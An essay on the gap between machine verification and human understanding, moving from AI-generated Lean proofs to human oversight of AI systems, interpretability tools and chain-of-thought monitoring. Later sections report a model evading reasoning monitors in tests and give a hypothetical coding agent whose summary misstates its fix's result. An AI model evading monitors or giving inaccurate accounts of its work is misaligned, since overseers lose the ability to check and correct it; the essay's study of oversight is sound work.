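Checking a theorem's statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that mathematicians could spend the time this saves judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. But reading the statement only tells them what has been proved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists confirmed that the model's roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said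 "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

When a written proof comes with Lean code, somebody also has to check that the two match. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate the argument with the wrong factorisation above into Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation in the code, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

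Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time. One estimate in its paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. If so, a mathematician who studies the paper may come to understand an argument that Lean hasn't checked, and few people will read the code that contains the checked one.

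### The four-colour theorem

This gap between checking and understanding is older than modern AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, too many to work through by hand, and used a computer to check them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians couldn't survey the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, meaning that nobody could go through it all and see that it worked. They had to trust the computer, much as scientists trust an experiment, and he argued that accepting the theorem therefore meant changing what counts as a proof. Georges Gonthier addressed part of this objection in 2005, when he finished checking a proof of the theorem with a proof assistant. That left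 little reason to fear a programming error, but people still couldn't survey the proof.

In a 1994 article that Boston Review calls the classic statement of the view, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the argument over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. People wanted to know why it was true, and they couldn't learn that from the computer's answer. A better checker could satisfy Tymoczko's worry about trust without providing the understanding Thurston wanted.

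### The machine-written mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain mistakes. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi points out that none of the three had a Lean proof.

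About 42% of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. But on 10 October 2026, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Even experts found some of the papers hard to read. One mathematician tried to follow the model's apparent solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

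AI proofs may be hard to understand partly because AI systems prove things in their own way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI proofs are wordy, dwell on local details and prefer algebra to structural insight. Its own experiment compared human and AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. In the results they cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs. These differences don't necessarily make AI proofs worse, but a mathematician's experience may be less help in following them.

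Mathematicians can use a result they don't understand. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture let him avoid some technical complications in his own work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the proof had not yet been checked.

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional proof. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, after running several independent checkers. So mathematicians know that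 the hypothesis is true, but Alpöge wrote that he was announcing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Like the Yang–Mills physicists, he doesn't seem to think he understands more than he does.

### Is it a problem if nobody follows the proof?

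In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September, Tao (2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. It was a good proxy for generations because people nearly always needed new ideas to solve a famous problem, and others could then study and simplify those ideas. If an AI system can produce the solution without anyone learning the ideas, a solved problem is weaker evidence that people understand more. Likewise, Tom's right answers give an examiner weaker evidence of his understanding when his program supplies them.

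*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and claims that an unreadable machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". That describes the checker's verdict, but the proof itself contains more. Its 17 million lines include every step of Alpöge's argument, and people can search them for ideas even if nobody reads them all. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) has begun doing this for OpenAI's October release. It treats a proof as a store of methods and searches the manuscripts, which cover 38 groups of results, for new constructions that might work elsewhere.

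Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that people change their ideas of what counts as understanding. They have already accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than one mathematician can fully absorb. Understanding an AI system's mathematics may likewise take a "village".

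This hope is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because people wrote the proof of the classification, so each part presumably had at least one person who understood it when it was new. Together they could then understand the proof the way the company that builds the 747 understands the plane, by combining what its engineers know. A machine-made proof may start without anyone who understands its parts. A village could still come to understand it, but its members would have to learn those parts first.

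### Turning a machine proof into one that people can explain

Some mathematicians have already done this with shorter proofs. For *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), an AI system called AxiomProver produced a proof in Lean, and the human authors then wrote the paper without AI. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) describes what such work involves. Lean code spells out all the bookkeeping and tends to use whichever library result is most convenient, even when another route would be clearer. The human authors had to understand the code, reconstruct the ideas behind it, and write an account that emphasized the important ideas and left out the routine ones. Deciding what to leave out requires some grasp of what the proof depends on, so it is better evidence of understanding than reciting every line.

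The person may also contribute something the machine didn't. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a central proposition and that the author rewrote the proof to make it easier to understand. He had earlier found a lower bound himself, and without it he wouldn't have thought of the theorem. When he asked Astra for lower bounds, it didn't find this one, though it could prove the bound once he stated it. A score based only on proofs would have missed his contribution of the bound.

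Explaining a proof can deepen a person's understanding of it. One of the mathematicians behind *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) found a new mechanism behind a recent proof while preparing a talk about it. The paper also cites Klowden and Tao's point that a reader can know that a proof is formally correct without knowing why it works or how it might generalise.

A clear rewrite of a proof doesn't establish that the reader understands it, though, because an AI system can write one too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's test is whether someone can show that a method, once seen, is natural. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) said in September that nobody had yet applied this test to OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, and that apparently nobody had read the whole paper. To judge a particular reader, an examiner needs a test in which software can't do the reader's explaining.

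### Three readers of one proof

Three hypothetical people find the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 as hard as everyone else finds research mathematics. Ruth knows only that Lean has accepted the proof. Karl has an AI system that will explain any line and answer questions about it. Ines can prove the key step again when somebody changes the theorem.

Ruth knows that the theorem is true. She could even try a what-if question by changing the final 1 to a 2 and running Lean again. Lean would report an error because the old factorisation no longer works. But the changed theorem is true, so she would learn from the error only that this proof fails. Even if we counted Lean as part of Ruth's mind, she would still have no idea why the theorem is true.

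Karl asks his software why x must be at least −1, and it answers that x + 1 is negative for any smaller x. If he sees how a negative factor makes the product negative, he has understood part of the proof with the software's help. If he only reads the answer aloud, he has done no more than the city planner. The examiner can tell these cases apart by turning off the software and asking what would happen if the factor were x + 3. She should also score the software's answers to her original questions when it works without Karl.

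The examiner gives Ines x³ − 3x + 2 and asks how low x can go before the expression turns negative. Ines finds that it equals (x + 2)(x − 1)², so the answer is −2. She may have learned by rote to look for a squared factor, so the examiner asks whether x³ − x is ever negative when x is at least −1. This factors into x(x − 1)(x + 1), with no squared factor. Ines can say that it is negative between 0 and 1 because only x − 1 is negative there. She could use paper for all of this, or let Lean check her algebra.

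The main accounts of understanding give these verdicts, some of them inferred from what their defenders say about other cases:

| Account | Ruth, with the verdict | Karl, with software to query | Ines, who can prove a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding as a grasp in the person's mind | Doesn't understand why the theorem holds | Understands the parts where he sees why the reply is right | Understands the key step |
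| Understanding as an ability | Doesn't understand | Understands only what he could apply to a new case himself | Understands the key step |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's what-if inference | Understands very little, even together with Lean | Understands jointly with the software, as far as its answers are right | Understands, by herself or with her tools |
| Toon's extended view | Doesn't understand | Understands if he uses the replies to make the connections, but not if the software makes them all | Understands, even if she needs paper |

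All four accounts require more than verification for understanding, and Ines qualifies under each of them. They differ mainly over Karl, and most of that disagreement disappears once the examiner knows what Karl can do with the replies.

The test with variants suits Lean proofs particularly well because they are also programs. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how people understand software can help with machine-made proofs. For his thesis in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining programs. Someone who maintains a program has to know what else will change when she changes a line, and Ines shows the same kind of knowledge about her proof.

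Ines gets credit only for the step she can handle, and that limit matters more for a proof of 17 million lines. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach and hopes to simplify and explain the argument himself. He may therefore be like Ines for the overall strategy and like Ruth for much of the detail.

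One could test this with a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It has a symmetry much like that of Riemann's zeta function, but the corresponding hypothesis is false for it. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to this function. Someone who could explain which step fails and why, without asking Claude, would understand something important about why the hypothesis is true, even if she had read very little of the code.

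## Judge the claim that people can still comprehend advanced AI systems

Ruth can know that her theorem is true without understanding it, because Lean has checked every step of the proof against an exact statement. No comparable program exists for an AI system that ranks job applicants or writes software, because nobody can state exactly what a fair ranking or a safe assistant would be. People who rely on such systems need either some understanding of them or another good reason to trust them.

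The claim that people can still comprehend advanced AI systems is too vague to test until someone specifies who understands, what aspect of the system, with which tools, and for what purpose. For example, a manager named Nora who oversees an AI system that ranks job applicants may know how it treats typical applications but have no idea what happens inside it. The engineers who built it know how they trained it, but they can't say what most of the billions of numbers produced by training do. Nora and the engineers could all say "I understand the system" and mean different things.

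A testable version of the claim might be that Nora, using the explanation program that came with the system, can say how an applicant's rank would change if one detail of the application changed. An examiner can easily find the correct answer by changing that detail and running the system again. The examiner can then score Nora with the program, Nora without it, and the program alone.

### What the understanding is for

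Nora may only want to predict what the system will do. For familiar kinds of applicant, a record of past rankings would work as well for her as the table of take-off speeds did for Tom. The record wouldn't help with a new kind of applicant, such as people who trained abroad, but a good tool could still predict how the system would rank them. So Nora can predict what the system will do without understanding it herself, as long as the tool is reliable.

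Nora has to test the tool to find out whether it is reliable. Suppose it reports that the system ignores age. She can't verify this by asking the tool again. She could submit two applications that differ only in graduation year and compare their ranks, but she would have to know that a graduation year indicates a person's age. A colleague or a second program could suggest the test, but she would still need to judge whether it was fair.

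The third purpose is acting when the tool or the system fails. To press a stop button, Nora only needs to know when to press it and what will happen to the applications in the queue. If she has to continue ranking applicants by hand, she needs to know what makes a good one, which means understanding hiring more than understanding AI. Either way, she must have this knowledge without the tool, as the *Palau*'s navigator did when the gyrocompass failed.

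Finally, Nora may have to answer for a decision. A rejected applicant asks why, and she reads out the tool's explanation, that he has too little experience in logistics. He replies that he ran a warehouse for six years. If she can't say whether this should have counted, she is only relaying the tool's explanation. She could still reasonably justify her decision to rely on the system by pointing to its record, but that wouldn't tell the applicant why he was rejected.

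Three of the four purposes therefore need some understanding of Nora's own, though seldom of the system's inner workings.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems in certain sensitive fields, including hiring, as high-risk. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

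| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for Nora |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | She knows that few foreign-trained applicants were in the developers' tests, and notices if their ranks drop |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems (automation bias) | She doesn't treat a high rank as proof that someone is good |
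| Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available | She knows that the top applicant may still not be good enough to hire |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it without losing applications |

Nothing on the list requires her to know how the system works inside, which seems sensible given what she needs the understanding for. The mention of interpretation tools suggests that lawmakers accept understanding that a person has only with a tool's help.

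However, Article 14 is mainly a design rule. It requires developers to make this understanding possible but doesn't specify how to check whether a particular overseer has it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person adds little, though, if both rely on the same explanation tool.

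These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects this year's amendments, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for AI in high-risk fields such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### AI-written explanations of a model's parts

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that mean little one by one. Researchers often use a program called a sparse autoencoder to convert them into features, each of which tends to become active for one kind of input, such as text about rivers. A model can have many thousands of features, so researchers have automated the job of explaining them. This automated interpretability goes roughly as follows:

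1. An AI model, the explainer, reads passages in which a feature was strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of rivers and lakes".
2. Another AI model, the judge, reads the explanation and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
3. Researchers score the explanation by how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

In the terms we used for Tom, this is a tool-alone score, because a high score shows that the judge can predict the feature from the explanation, but not that a person could.

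*C²R* (2026), which proposes a better way to train sparse autoencoders, also tested people in place of the AI judge. Three people repeated the procedure on 30 features of a small language model, making 450 predictions each. The usual judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with them 97.3% of the time, and scores based on their predictions correlated at 0.74 with scores based on the model's. This is some evidence that a person can learn about as much from such an explanation as an AI judge can. The 97.3% may make both look better than they are, because if most features are inactive in most passages, two judges who nearly always answered "inactive" would also nearly always agree. The correlation is probably more informative, but three people is a very small sample.

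People are also slow at this work. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study that began with 21 people and used two features of an image model, one that responded to leafless branches and another to water. Participants looked at five images marked with each feature's activity, said what the feature responded to, and predicted its activity in other images. Although the researchers had simplified the activity scores to low, medium and high, the two features together took people 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need about 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work, to do 10,000 features.

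Even then, she would know only what each feature responds to. Nora's system might have a feature that becomes active when an applicant has a gap in employment. She still wouldn't know whether the feature raises the applicant's rank, lowers it or makes no difference. Somebody would have to turn the feature up or down and see what happened to the ranking.

Studies of these tools don't always ask people for predictions. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave people 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles, and kept the evaluation open-ended so that people could use the tool as they saw fit. This is a good way to learn how people work with a tool, but what-if questions would show more directly what they had understood. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring how much an explanation adds to what people can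 do without it. When its method was applied to an earlier experiment on judging whether a text was positive or negative, almost none of the types of explanation added anything. A trial run without explanations could have warned the experimenters that this might happen.

### Reading an AI system's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is in ordinary language, so Nora could read it without special training. But a reader can follow every sentence and still be wrong about which ones affected the answer.

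Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on 80 people with university degrees. They took reasoning that two AI models had written about simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. On 50 questions, participants then had to pick from four options the sentence that the later one depended on.

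In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates these facts, adds "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a little later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. This last sentence depended on the "Hmm", though most readers would probably guess that it depended on the restatement. Without the "Hmm", the model started to write about what it should find first.

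Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. When at least half of the participants chose the same answer to a question, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

Deleting sentences tests only which sentence prompts the next one, which may not be the sentence that justifies it. The length of the sprints was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it there after the restatement was deleted. A reader who chose the restatement could have understood the arithmetic and been wrong only about the model. But somebody who reads the reasoning to find out how the model works is making that same mistake.

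Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured something closer to what an overseer would want to know, which is how much a step changes the final answer:

importance of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

They estimated each chance by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup, changed nothing. After the second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

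Du and colleagues then asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Special training brought a judge close to that limit when the model's final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. Because the judges were AIs, the result doesn't show how well people would do. But it suggests that some of the information isn't in the text, and if so, no one could recover it by reading carefully.

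Long reasoning is also tiring to read. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found it repetitive and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. To check a step, they had to search the web or compare it with what they already knew.

People can't read everything that a busy system writes, so companies use other software, called monitors, to read it and flag anything suspicious. These monitors depend on the system's reasoning revealing what it is doing. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and monitors sometimes failed to catch it misbehaving in tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's fuller report, which calls the decrease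 in monitorability "substantial", and notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI added that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean that a model behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. Some of the improvement is probably real, since a model's actions can reveal misbehaviour even when its reasoning doesn't. But an overseer who sees only the number of flags can't tell how much is real. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

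### Summaries of code

People who oversee AI-written software may read only the AI's summary of it. Suppose Nora's company tells a coding agent to stop the ranking system from penalising gaps in employment. The agent removes the code that checks for gaps and reports, "Employment gaps no longer affect ranking." But the program still gives points for total years worked, so a parent who took three years off still ranks lower. The summary accurately describes what the agent set out to do but is wrong about the result.

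Nora could catch this without reading any code. She would have to ask what would happen to two applicants of the same age and training, one with a three-year gap, and then run both applications. Someone who trusted the summary wouldn't think to ask. Programmers may not either, since the programming experiments described earlier suggest that people understand code less well when they had an AI system write it.

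Summaries may also make readers too confident that nothing important is missing. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports a study in which separate groups of people rated different versions of an AI model's reasoning. People rated the raw reasoning as the least interpretable. When asked whether the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps, readers of the raw text gave a median rating of 3.33, and readers of summaries gave 4.54. Summaries leave out steps by design, and although their readers may have been right that nothing important was missing, they couldn't know without seeing the full reasoning.

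### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

None of these findings shows that people can't learn the concepts an advanced system uses. The best evidence that they can comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human concepts could be found in its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that people didn't have yet and tried to teach those concepts to people.

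When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and searched its network for a pattern of activity that was stronger in the preferred one. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They then kept only candidates that passed two tests:

- Could another player learn it? They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
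- Was it new? They kept concepts that AlphaZero's own games could account for better than grandmasters' games could, which eliminated another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2% of candidates survived. Many of the others were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that the rest were beyond human understanding.

The pupils were four of the best players in the world. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but nobody told them what the concepts were. Finally, they solved new puzzles involving the same concepts without AlphaZero's help.

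| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour is worth the extra moves because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which lets White sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved, which a player could work out by grasping the idea but not by merely memorising the moves. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four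 new ones afterwards.

The lessons didn't always work. One concept involved improving one's position instead of hurrying to win back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. According to Schut and colleagues, players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Those answers counted as mistakes, so players may have understood more than their scores show.

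This is much better evidence of understanding than a high rating or an AI judge's score, because the grandmasters applied what they had learned to new problems on their own. But the study had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and admit that the lessons may have worked partly by making the players more inclined to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time.

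The grandmasters also learned more about chess than about AlphaZero. They got better at predicting some of its choices, but nobody asked them to predict when it would go wrong. Chess is also an unusually favourable subject, because its rules are fixed, players can test a doubtful idea on the board, and the grandmasters already had many years of expertise. Nora would need concepts taken from a system that judges people, where it's much less clear what a good judgement is.

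### Believing the tool and doubting the system

A defender of the extended mind might say that Nora doesn't need lessons, because if her explanation program is part of her mind, she already understands whatever she and the program understand together.

This conflicts with her job. The program meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions only if she believes its output automatically, and Article 14 requires that she be able to stay aware of her tendency to do so.

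Inga's memory would still be part of her mind if she sometimes checked it, so perhaps Nora could trust the program by default and check it when something looks odd. That removes part of the conflict, but Nora would need something other than the program to check it against, just as Inga needs a map if she doubts her memory of 53rd Street.

She could also trust the program's output and question only the ranking system, just as an astronomer treats the telescope as an extension of her eyes and asks questions only about the stars. This works if the program is separate from the system and she has good reason to trust it. It doesn't work for written reasoning, because the system she is questioning also writes the explanation, and she can't doubt the system while automatically believing its explanation.

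### Microscopes and calibration

Nora's explanation program is itself an AI system, so somebody has to check it. A second AI system could do this, but somebody would have to check that one too. Adding more systems helps only if they make different mistakes. *C²R* reports similar results when GPT-5 did the scoring instead of GPT-5-mini, with correlations above 0.81. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

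Many biologists trust microscopes without being able to explain the optics, and Nora likewise doesn't have to know how her program works. But biologists have better grounds for trust than habit, because they can look at a slide with lines ruled a hundredth of a millimetre apart and see whether the microscope gives the right spacing. Someone with a new telescope can read a distant sign through it, then walk over to check the reading. This is calibration, and it requires cases where the answer is known without the instrument.

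Researchers can create such cases for AI tools. They can train a small model to penalise employment gaps and see whether the explanation program finds the penalty. They can also have people predict from an explanation what a system will do, then run the system to check. The studies of written reasoning were calibrations of this kind. Levy and colleagues, and Du and colleagues, used experiments to measure which steps mattered, compared the results with what readers inferred from the text, and found the text a poor guide. OpenAI's researchers knew what their monitors should catch because they had told the model to misbehave.

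Those tests also show a limit of the comparison with microscopes. A microscope works about as well on one slide as on the next, but the same kind of monitoring worked less well on Astra than on Sol, so an AI tool may need recalibrating for every new model. The known cases must also resemble the problems researchers want to find. If researchers plant only penalties for employment gaps, a perfect result is little evidence that the tool would notice a penalty for foreign names.

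Nora also has to know what a calibrated tool's results mean. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unfair rankings and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones, and 1 ranking in 100 is unfair. Out of 10,000 rankings, it flags 90 of the 100 unfair ones and 495 of the 9,900 fair ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct (90 out of 585). An overseer who accepted every flag would mostly be overturning fair rankings. Ignoring all the flags out of frustration with the false alarms would mean missing every unfair ranking.

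So calibration can give Nora good reason to trust a tool without understanding it, much as Lean's small kernel does for Ruth. That is enough to predict what a system will do in cases like those in the test. But she still has to judge which cases are alike, and calibration won't help her explain to the man from the warehouse why he was rejected.

### Whether the gap will widen

People who expect tools to keep us informed can point to the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues argue that we should treat advanced systems as sources of knowledge and demand that they teach us the principles behind their decisions. On this view, a system becomes a better teacher as it becomes more capable. No one person would have to understand a whole system, since a company could divide that work among many people, as the makers of the 747 do with a plane.

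Others expect people to fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them. As AI systems take over that work, people could gradually lose influence without any one system seizing power. Their argument is mainly about influence, but people could lose comprehension in the same way. A company that no longer needs anyone to rank applicants has little reason to train people to do it, and in ten years it may have nobody who can tell when the ranking is wrong.

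The two sides disagree more about whether anyone will make the effort to teach people than about what people can learn. The AlphaZero study needed a team of researchers, four exceptional pupils and a great deal of filtering to convey parts of a few concepts. Nothing in it suggests that the pupils had reached their limit. But a company under pressure to release its next model may not pay for such lessons when a fluent summary costs almost nothing and satisfies readers more.

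There is little evidence about the trend. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Astra suggests a widening gap, but it covers only two models and measures the performance of monitors rather than people. A company could learn more by giving its overseers the same kind of what-if test with each new model, both with and without their tools. If their scores held up with the tools but fell without them, the overseers could still predict what the system would do, but they would be losing the ability to notice when their tools were wrong.
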